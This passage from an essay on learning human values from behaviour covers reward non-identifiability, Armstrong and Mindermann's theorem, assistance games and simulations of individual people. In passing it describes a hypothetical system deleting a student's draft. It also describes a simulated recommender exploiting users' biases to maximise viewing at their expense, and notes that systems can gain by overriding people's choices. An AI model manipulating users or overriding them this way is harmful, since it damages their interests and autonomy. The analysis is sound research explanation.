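| New, keep | New or worn, 50% each | 0 | −4.5 |
| New, replace | New | −5 | −5 |
| Worn, keep | Worn | −2 | −1 |
| Worn, replace | New | −5 | +5 |

For example, the alternative reward is −2 + 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = −1 for keeping a worn engine and −5 + 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 5 for replacing it.

Under the true reward, the best policy is to keep new engines and replace worn ones. Replacing a worn engine at once gives a discounted total of −18.97, and waiting one more step gives −19.07. Under the alternative reward, the totals are −8.97 and −9.07. The gap and the best policy are the same under both rewards, so an observer could not learn which one is true from this garage's choices, however long they watched.

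Suppose that the supplier starts sending faulty parts, so that a worn engine is still worn after a replacement. Under the true reward, it is best to keep the worn engine forever, at a total cost of 20. Under the alternative reward, each useless replacement earns 5, so a machine with that reward would replace the engine at every step, at a true cost of 50. The alternative reward turns the benefit of having a new engine into a bonus for replacing one, which the machine receives even when the engine is still worn.

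The ambiguity is harmless if the environment doesn't change. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the observed probabilities is enough to calculate how much better one policy is than another by the person's own reward, even though this logarithm may differ greatly from that reward. A system that only compared ways of running the original garage could use it safely. But an agent that acts in a household changes the consequences of the family's own actions. If it wakes the daughter and makes her breakfast, for example, staying in bed no longer has the consequences it had in the record.

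Traffic planners face the same problem when they add a toll or close a road. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, reviewed methods for learning travellers' preferences from their journeys and found little evidence about real interventions or transfer to other road networks. They warn that a flexible reward can also reflect things other than preference, such as a route being unavailable. For example, a driver who doesn't take a ferry because he has never heard of it will appear to dislike ferries.

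Learned rewards can sometimes predict behaviour even when conditions change. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. Some predictions are also the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, so an analyst can make them without choosing among the rewards.

### What removes the ambiguity

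Recording more of the same behaviour does not distinguish between rewards that would all produce it. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded histories. But they measure the error by its effect on the fit, so a change in the weights that leaves behaviour the same counts as zero error.

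Watching the same person in a second environment can remove this ambiguity. Suppose Zurcher's choices are slightly random, and an observer measures their frequencies both before and after the faulty parts arrive. An alternative reward can match both sets of frequencies only if h is the same for new and worn engines, in which case it just adds a constant to every reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), as summarised by Rawat and Rust, proved more generally that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ enough. When the dynamics are nearly the same, small errors in the measured frequencies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

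An observing agent can benefit from this without acting, through natural experiments such as a supplier's failure or a family's move to another house. But it has to assume that the person's values stayed the same while their circumstances changed. This assumption is reasonable for a mechanic who gets a bad batch of parts, but less so for a teenager who has moved to a new city.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can also help to identify it. Rust's straight line through zero ruled out most of the alternatives, including any bonus for replacing an engine. In robotics, researchers sometimes assume that the reward depends only on the state and not on the action. If each action also has a fully predictable result, a suitable method can recover the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this approach on a simulated four-legged ant. After training, the experimenters disabled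 two of its legs. A controller from a method that didn't separate the reward from the environment failed completely, while an ant with the separately learned reward developed a new crawling gait. But rewards in economic decisions rarely depend on the state alone, because actions have costs of their own.

Economists more often use an *anchor action*, whose reward they already know in every state. If invoices show that replacing an engine costs 5 whether it is new or worn, then h must be zero for both, and the observer can calculate the remaining rewards from the choice frequencies. A study of people who read serialised fiction used a similar anchor, assuming that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from it from then on.

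If the anchor is false, the data can't reveal the error. Suppose an analyst assumes that keeping an engine is always free. The reward that fits the garage's choices is then about +0.27 for replacing a worn engine and −3.36 for replacing a new one. This reward reproduces every choice, but it makes replacing a worn engine slightly positive even when the replacement is useless, so an analyst who relies on it will give the wrong advice when the faulty parts arrive. The analyst can check a garage's costs against its invoices, but it is hard to name an action whose value to a teenager is known on every morning of the year. Even doing nothing, the obvious candidate, often has downsides.

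### Wants and beliefs

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows what the person believes about the consequences of their actions. Usually the analyst assumes *rational expectations*, meaning that the person's beliefs match how often each consequence actually occurs. Methods that learn rewards directly from recorded transitions, without modelling the environment, rely on the same assumption implicitly. If the assumption is wrong, the analyst will mistake false beliefs for unusual preferences.

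Rust's study contains an example. He split the running cost into three parts:

c(x) = m(x) + μ(x) · b(x)

Here m is ordinary maintenance and running expenses, μ is the probability of a breakdown, and b is the cost of one, including lost goodwill. Rust had no data on m or μ, so he could estimate only the total. Suppose Zurcher believes that an engine has a 10% chance of failing in the coming month and that a failure costs $1,000. His expected loss is $100, and he would make the same decisions if he believed the chance was 1% and the cost was $10,000. If someone then showed him that the true chance is 1%, his expected loss would fall to $10 in the first case and stay at $100 in the second.

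Choices provide far too little information to determine beliefs. Rust divided mileage into 90 levels, so a perfect record of Zurcher's choices would provide 90 replacement probabilities, one for each level. A full set of beliefs about the next month's mileage, for every level and both actions, has more than 16,000 entries.

When the reward is known, however, an observer can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2025 study of professional tennis, on which Rust also worked, that gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By restricting the form of the beliefs servers could hold, the researchers could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances. They argue that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. This conclusion depends on the reward being right, since a server who also enjoyed hitting spectacular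 aces would appear in the analysis to have false beliefs about winning.

Cognitive scientists have built models that infer a person's beliefs and wants together by assuming that the person plans using beliefs that may be false. An observing agent could give these models evidence of what each person has seen and heard. If the camera shows that the daughter never saw the new bus timetable, her late start is weak evidence of how much she cares about being on time. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has yet been done on distinguishing false beliefs from an inability to choose well, and an observer of people who do not choose rationally would have to account for both.

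### People who respond to one another

Unlike Zurcher's engines, people change their behaviour in response to someone else's policy. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studied a game in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. In their main example, rangers decide where to patrol and poachers decide where to hunt.

Suppose the rangers patrol the north on a random half of days and the south on the rest. One poacher gains 2 by hunting where there are no rangers and loses 2 where there are. He chooses by softmax, and each area is worth zero to him on average, so he hunts in each half the time. A second poacher doesn't care about rangers and is indifferent between the areas, so he also hunts in each half the time. If the rangers then move permanently to the north, the second poacher still hunts there half the time, but the first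 does so only about 2% of the time. The rangers could not have predicted this difference, however many days they had observed under the old patrols.

In this example, the rangers could have learned more by watching a different patrol. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no single policy reveals enough. Whichever one the leader follows, and however much data there is, no method can guarantee with a probability above one half that the leader's plan will come within a certain distance of the best one.

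To remedy this, their algorithm has the leader estimate the follower's reward from the responses so far, then choose a policy partly to help resolve the uncertainties that matter for its own plans. After K rounds, the leader's shortfall from the best plan is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so four times as many rounds cut it by about half. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the hardest cases. The guarantee assumes that the follower is a softmax chooser whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They tested the method in artificial games and a simulated wildlife reserve.

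This result affects Hibbard's design because his surrogates are people's partners in conversation. If a surrogate always treats its person in the same considerate way, it may hide differences between people that would appear if the acting agent followed a different policy. A record of how people respond to one another would help, since parents, teachers and friends follow many different policies, but Hibbard's observing agent cannot ask for the particular variation it needs.

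### Learning by taking part

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because they share the reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human wants, and the human has a reason to teach it.

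Suppose the robot works in the garage with the faulty parts, considers only the present step, and gives the true and alternative rewards equal probability. The average reward is −1.5 for keeping a worn engine and zero for replacing it, so a robot that had to guess would replace it. If the robot could first ask a question that revealed the reward function, it would keep the engine in one case and replace it in the other, for an average of 1.5. Asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 1.5. A robot with only the old records could not get the answer.

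Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that people who want to teach a robot should not always act as they would alone. For example, someone might take a longer route to show the robot several things they value. People who know that a system is learning from them may exaggerate, demonstrate or conceal, and a passive observer who assumes they are acting as they would alone will misread their behaviour. In an assistance game, the robot can allow for teaching, but the theory assumes that the human knows the reward and wants the robot to maximise it, so it does not cover a person who is trying to mislead the robot.

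Stuart Russell, a coauthor, later made the approach central to *Human Compatible*, which Hibbard compared with his own design in 2019. A robot in an assistance game learns while it acts. In Hibbard's design, only the surrogates could ask people questions, and he doesn't say what would make them ask useful ones. To choose its questions with an assistance game, a surrogate would need a prior over its person's values and a model of how that person's answers and actions depend on those values, both of which the observing stage was supposed to supply.

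## When people do not choose rationally

The methods that recover costs from Harold Zurcher's records assume that he chose well, apart from some randomness. But people also make systematic mistakes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the system assumes that the student cares mostly about the short term, it may conclude that they enjoy writing all night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again.

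A system could avoid the problem by copying people, mistakes included, but imitation can at best match human performance, as *What is ambitious value learning?* points out. To help the student meet deadlines, a system has to separate what the student wants from the mistakes the student makes in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this cannot be done from behaviour alone.

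### Three explanations for a skipped breakfast

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume that the learner already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing new from more observation.

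Suppose the daughter skips breakfast every time she has the choice. At least three pairs are compatible with this.

| Planner | Reward for skipping | Reward for eating |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent: skips whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

In the first pair, she wants to skip breakfast. In the second, she wants to eat it but always does the opposite of what she wants. In the third, she wants nothing. An assistant that accepted the first explanation would let her sleep, and one that accepted the second would bring her toast.

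Watching people in a second environment doesn't help here, though it can remove much of the ambiguity about their rewards when they choose rationally. The option with the lowest value under −R always has the highest value under R, so the rational and anti-rational pairs make the same predictions in every house the family could move to.

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives is enough to prove this. Observed behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

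An earlier result by Everitt and colleagues limits how much hedging can help an acting agent. Whatever the agent does, its regret will be at least half of the greatest possible under some reward function. With two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the greatest regret is 2, when the agent picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Flipping a coin keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

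### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Results like this are called *no-free-lunch theorems*, and we can usually get around them by preferring simple explanations. Countless programs fit three mornings of kettle records, but a prior that favours short programs picks out a sensible rule. The explanation that a daughter always acts against her own wishes seems contrived, so we might expect the same prior to reject it.

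Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it won't. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Their argument starts from the simplest compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the person's policy, so adding a few bits to a program for the pair gives a program for the policy.

A few more bits of code turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. The indifferent planner returns the policy, and its reward function is zero everywhere. For the rational pair, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational pair adds two minus signs to the rational pair, one in the reward function and one in the planner. If the conversions take 200 bits and the shortest compatible pair takes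 a million, each of these *degenerate* pairs takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

Suppose we had found a sensible pair, one that describes the daughter's real wants and failings. We could also put minus signs on its planner and reward function, which would give another pair of about the same length that fits the same behaviour but has the opposite values.

A few bits can still matter, because under the prior in Hibbard's book, a pair that is ten bits longer stays 1,024 times less probable however much data arrives. A learner might therefore favour the true pair over its negative because it has fewer minus signs, but this would be an accident of notation. A programmer could write Rust's model of Zurcher as a program that minimises a column of numbers. Nothing in that program determines whether the numbers are costs that Zurcher sensibly avoids or benefits that he perversely throws away.

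The argument also assumes a programming language in which the conversions are short. The theorem is false in a language that encodes the true pair as a single symbol and every other pair as an enormously long string. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But someone would have to know the true pair already to design a language that favours it.

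They also conjecture that sensible pairs are considerably longer than degenerate ones, which would make a simplicity prior favour the degenerate pairs. They argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which answer to a gambling problem is rational after hearing an argument. A sensible pair therefore contains information about whoever judges what counts as a mistake, and the policy does not supply that information.

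The conjecture is the least secure part of the argument. A program for the policy must also reproduce the effect of the social security numbers, so that detail doesn't make the sensible pair longer by comparison. If brains produce behaviour from something like a reward function and a planner, a sensible pair may be among the shortest descriptions of the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be about as short, and the learner still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

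Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold when simplicity depends on a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring a simple reward function still allows the indifferent pair, and requiring a simple planner still allows the other two. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow mixtures, such as a daughter who is indifferent on weekdays and anti-rational at weekends.

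Hibbard's observing agent selects programs by fit and length, so it has the same problem. Its model could predict the whole family perfectly yet contain no reward functions, or contain ones with the wrong sign.

### Supplying the missing assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and where that person goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Other normative assumptions rank a person's wants, for instance by putting moral values above tastes.

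Even a crude assumption of this kind, such as that misery is a sign of not getting what one wants, would count against the anti-rational explanation of the skipped breakfast. A daughter who did the opposite of what she wanted every morning would presumably look miserable, so if she is cheerful, that is evidence that she doesn't want breakfast.

Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to the labels in a partly labelled dataset. They think writing a complete list by hand would be prohibitively complex, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see what the system does, and revise them. An observing agent would also often overhear people judging one another and could learn to predict those judgements. But its designers would still have to tell it to treat the judgements as evidence of what people want, and decide whose judgement counts when the father and daughter disagree.

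Assumptions about the planner can also be wrong, which can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises several results on this. If the assumed planner is wrong, the inferred reward function is almost always wrong. The softmax rule leads to the right policies only if people take the best action more often than any other. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, even a tiny error in the assumed planner can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

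However, people's mistakes can help the learner infer what they value if it knows what kind of mistakes they make. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so the choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person risks going for the larger reward, so the choice shows which one it is.

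A single setting for how rational a person is can be too coarse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method for learning from demonstrators who neglect some features of a task. The robot directs the person's attention to those features, then collects a second set of demonstrations. It assumes the same reward for both sets but different degrees of rationality, which can also vary by feature. An agent that only observes couldn't direct anyone's attention, but it might find occasions when someone else did.

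*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) discusses a related problem in training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' answers. A method that gives less weight to every judgement made in a situation that tends to cause bias also discounts the judgements of people who avoided it.

### Learning the mistakes from examples

If some of a person's wants are known, a system can use those cases to learn how the person plans, then infer the other wants. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators moving around small grids, each with seven squares that gave positive or negative reward. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve types also chose with softmax randomness.

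The system used a neural network as its planner. The researchers then had an optimal planner pursue the rewards the system had inferred, and measured what fraction of the maximum possible true reward the optimal planner earned.

| How the system models the demonstrator | True reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes softmax choices | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
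| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last system predicted the demonstrators well but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. When the researchers kept the rewards and moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's moves, compared with 63.6% for the system that started from a rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes this problem of predicting people without learning what they want, and a modest assumption that people are roughly rational was enough to avoid most of it.

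With a perfect demonstrator, learning the planner also earned less reward than using an exact model of rational planning. The network trained on known rewards earned 86.9% of the possible reward, and the exact model earned 98.1%. But when the demonstrator's choices became slightly random, the exact model earned only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that a practical system would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

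Schwarzer and colleagues later came close to the maximum on the same benchmark without modelling a planner. They trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards were known. They also tested the method on simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go and never picked the object up. A score of 0 meant the object ended as far from its destination as it started, and 1 meant it got there. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Robots that imitated the demonstrator scored 0 or below.

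In another test, the demonstrator always reached towards the mirror image of the goal. The system still inferred nearly the right reward, because it had learned from its training examples that this kind of demonstrator goes to the wrong side. So with examples where the reward is known, a system can identify even a planner much like the anti-rational one. Most of the method's failures occurred when the robot reached situations that the reward examples didn't cover.

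Both experiments used simulated demonstrators, whose rewards the researchers had written. Known rewards are harder to find for people. An experimenter can pay volunteers to play a game, but a teenager may make different mistakes in the game than at breakfast. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and they call this a strong assumption. Schwarzer and colleagues' method also requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use.

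People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much the person enjoys them. If we assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can do well by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. But under this assumption, no method is guaranteed to find out how much better the best choice is than the others. If the daughter tries every breakfast in the cupboard and settles on porridge, her choices don't show whether she finds toast disgusting or nearly as good as porridge.

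The observer can learn more if the person chooses by softmax and their estimates of each option converge to its true value. If the daughter eventually chooses porridge 73% of the time and toast 27%, porridge is better by one unit. To calculate this, the observer must know how strongly her choices respond to value. If they respond twice as strongly as the observer assumes, the real difference is only half a unit.

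### Speech, pulses and poker

An observing agent would also record what people say, but speaking is an action, so the theorem applies to it too. An anti-rational planner could make someone who loves breakfast say "I hate breakfast". Speech is strong evidence only if we assume that people usually know what they want and say so. Hibbard's second stage asks a modelled person to rate possible futures, but someone must interpret those answers too. Physical measurements have the same limitation, because a racing heart can accompany fear or excitement.

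Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to test whether looking inside the brain would settle the matter. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has those two cards. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call.

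If Alice were a program, we could read her code. If the code estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above half, she would appear to want money. If it estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when the chance was below half, she would appear to want Bob. But this interpretation relies on the programmer having named the variables accurately. Patterns in a brain have no names, so researchers would have to decide what each one stands for, which again requires assumptions.

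### Is there a single reward function to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as having a reward function that the learner can't identify. Charlie Steiner doubts that there is one. In *Humans aren't agents*, he compares people to a thermostat that turns on a furnace when its sensor reads below a set temperature. We can usefully describe the thermostat as wanting the house to be warm. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing about them and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. A description that predicted its behaviour in every situation would refer to voltages rather than wants.

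Steiner applies this to himself. Given the foods available to his distant ancestors, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables, but in a modern shop he eats Doritos. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would behave like someone who wants more heroin. Each description fits his behavior only in some environments, and he argues that none is the true one.

A reader replied that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it, and that a model that treats people as complicated thermostats would never predict that one of them would write an essay about thermostats. Steiner agreed that people want things in the ordinary sense and denied only that any one account of their wants is privileged over the others.

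If Steiner is right, normative assumptions partly determine which account of a person the system will serve, and there is no true answer to check the result against. He suggests that an AI might have to learn from people how they model one another. His objection also limits what the experiments can show, since simulated demonstrators have a single reward function only because a programmer gave them one.

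### Learning people's weaknesses first

Gorman and Armstrong argue that learning about people's irrationality is dangerous in itself. They simulated a recommendation system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and succeeds if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationality, such as cliffhangers. The user has a matching set of ten numbers. If D is the distance between the video and the user on the preference features, and E the distance on the irrational ones, the probability of watching to the end is

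exp(−D² − E²)

The user's benefit from watching a video is 10 − 100D², where zero means the video is worth as much to the user as what they would otherwise have done. Only the preference features affect this benefit. Suppose one video has D² = 0.05 and E² = 0.7, and another has D² = 0.15 and E² = 0.1. The user would gain 5 from watching the first and has a 47% chance of finishing it, but would lose 5 from watching the second and has a 78% chance of finishing it. The system recommends the second because the user is more likely to finish it.

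In the simulation, when a system knew all ten of the user's numbers, the user watched about 77% of its videos and got an average reward of about −2.4. When a system always picked the video that best matched the user's preferences, the user watched only about 46% of its videos but got an average reward of about +3.

Gorman and Armstrong also compared a system that started with only the user's preferences and one that started with only the user's irrationalities. They were equally good at getting the user to watch videos. The system that started with preferences did less harm early on, then more as it learned the irrationalities. The other at first exploited the irrationalities as much as it could, and its recommendations improved as it learned the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and then working out values from behaviour.

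The simulation illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because its designers made irrational features worthless to the user and gave most of the systems a goal that ignored the user's benefit. Starting with the preferences only delayed the harm, since the systems all moved towards the same result as they learned. The advice is also hard to follow, because inferring values from behaviour requires some account of how people err. But ignoring human error causes problems too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that agents trained by playing against copies of themselves, without regard to human biases, perform poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks.

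Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a system that maximises a person's true reward function can gain by overriding their choices if the person is less than fully rational. Their formal model has no term for self-determination, so the person's loss of control counts as a harm only if their reward function penalises it.

In Hibbard's design, the observing agent could learn to predict people long before anyone had settled what they value. This is a particular problem for the design because an acting agent built to sell videos would need only those predictions, while one built to serve the family would also need the right normative assumptions.

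## Models of individual people built from interviews and behaviour

Researchers can already build a rough model of a particular person by giving a language model an account of that person and asking it to answer as that person would. This doesn't require working out what the person wants. But most of these models learn from people's answers to questions, whereas an observing agent would learn largely from people's behaviour.

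### A two-hour interview

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built models of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding its own follow-up questions. The interview began with the person's life story. To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

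The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The simulations' survey answers matched the person's 69% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing.

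Participants repeated their own survey answers only 81% of the time in the second round, so Park and colleagues divided each simulation's score by the participant's own consistency. Suppose the daughter answers 100 questions, and two weeks later she gives the same answer to 80 of them. A simulation that matches 68 of her original answers has a *normalised accuracy* of 68/80, or 0.85, which was the average in the study. People often misread this figure as the share of answers the simulation got right, which in this example is 68%.

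Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose the daughter answers yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of her answers then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 1.10.

For comparison with the 0.85, a simulation given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and one given a paragraph the participant had written about themselves scored 0.70. So most of the 0.85 comes from what the language model had already learned about surveys and about people with similar profiles. Using the interview closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulation's score and the participant's own consistency.

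In a 2026 revision with a new title, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

| What the simulation had | Same survey answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% |

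Two years of progress in language models hardly changed the result for interviews, though the sets of questions differ slightly. The information about the person seems to limit accuracy more than the model's ability does. Even so, when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. They estimate that an interview states the answer to about one survey question in ten and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work.

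Park and two coauthors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, and did the revision afterwards.

### Games and experiments

The money games come closest to testing behaviour. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview differed from people's choices by 0.28 on average, and simulations given only the demographic profile differed by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gives an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible, but a two-hour interview about a person's life did not help to make them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves without showing how they behave when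 money or reputation is at stake.

The five experiments tested whether simulations respond to an intervention as people do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of a situation, then compared the effect on people with the effect on their simulations. The simulations distinguished large effects from small ones well, but those built from interviews exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 5.2, and those built from demographic profiles by 8.2. At a factor of five, a message that moves people by 0.2 standard deviations would appear to move them by one standard deviation. An agent that relied on these simulations to choose its actions would greatly overestimate its influence.

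### High accuracy, low correlation

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) set a harder test for a similar kind of model, the *digital twin*. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms.

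They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. For each question, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

| What the language model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
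| (Random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but random answers score 0.629. The gain in accuracy over the demographic facts was not statistically significant. The correlation did improve, but only to 0.20. If the answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. People's own inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. If their answers correlated at 0.7 from one fortnight to the next, dividing by 0.7 would raise the twins' correlation to only 0.28.

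Accuracy can be high while correlation is low, because most people give similar answers to most questions. Suppose four members of a family rate, from 1 to 7, how much they mind early mornings.

| | Own rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Father | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mother | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Daughter | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Model A predicts the family's average for every member. It is off by half a point on average, for an accuracy of 92%, but its correlation counts as zero because it makes the same prediction for everyone. Model B is off by two points every time, for an accuracy of 67%, but its correlation is perfect. Model A could be used to set one breakfast time for a whole town, but an agent that has to decide whom to wake first needs Model B.

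The choice of correlation also explains why the two studies' results seem so different. Park and colleagues originally calculated the correlation across the questions each person answered. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting which statements most people agree with.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a language model given no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the best configuration reached a correlation of 0.23.

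Park and colleagues checked for the same fault in their revision. Simulations given only a demographic profile agreed more with a generic simulation (75%) than with the real person (61%). Those given the interview and the survey answers agreed more with the real person (73%) than with a generic simulation (64%). The most likely reason for the better result is that these simulations predicted survey answers partly from other answers to the same survey, while Peng and colleagues asked about new things. If so, this is another gap in coverage, because someone's views on taxes are good evidence of their views on welfare but poor evidence of how they would treat a hiring algorithm.

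Some of the twins' errors were systematic. Their answers were more favourable to algorithmic hiring than those of their human counterparts, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. This bias would be awkward in Hibbard's design, because a model of society that shared it would understate how much people object to being modelled. The twins' answers also tended to reflect perfect knowledge that people didn't have, and didn't reproduce some well-known biases in human choice. Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a system that relied on them would serve those people better.

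### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model directly on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The model predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure, or moved to a new kind of task.

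Centaur's critics object mainly to calling it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour but not cognition. Centaur specifies no mechanism, and the same method would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing only outputs can fail to distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

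These objections matter to anyone who hopes to learn what people want by examining the inside of such a model, or of Hibbard's λ(h). They don't undermine the model's predictions, so a shopkeeper who wants to know what customers will buy can ignore them.

Predicting how new participants behave in an experiment is also different from modelling a particular person well. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT-4.1, possibly because Centaur is based on an older model or because of how the questions were formatted. A more recent model, Chiron, is aimed more directly at individuals. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes its training data, which combine about 1.07 million individual decisions with questionnaires and personal writing.

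### Records of conduct

Purchase logs, chat histories and records of movements are by-products of what a person does, so they can cover matters that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire, though they seldom include the person's reasons for acting.

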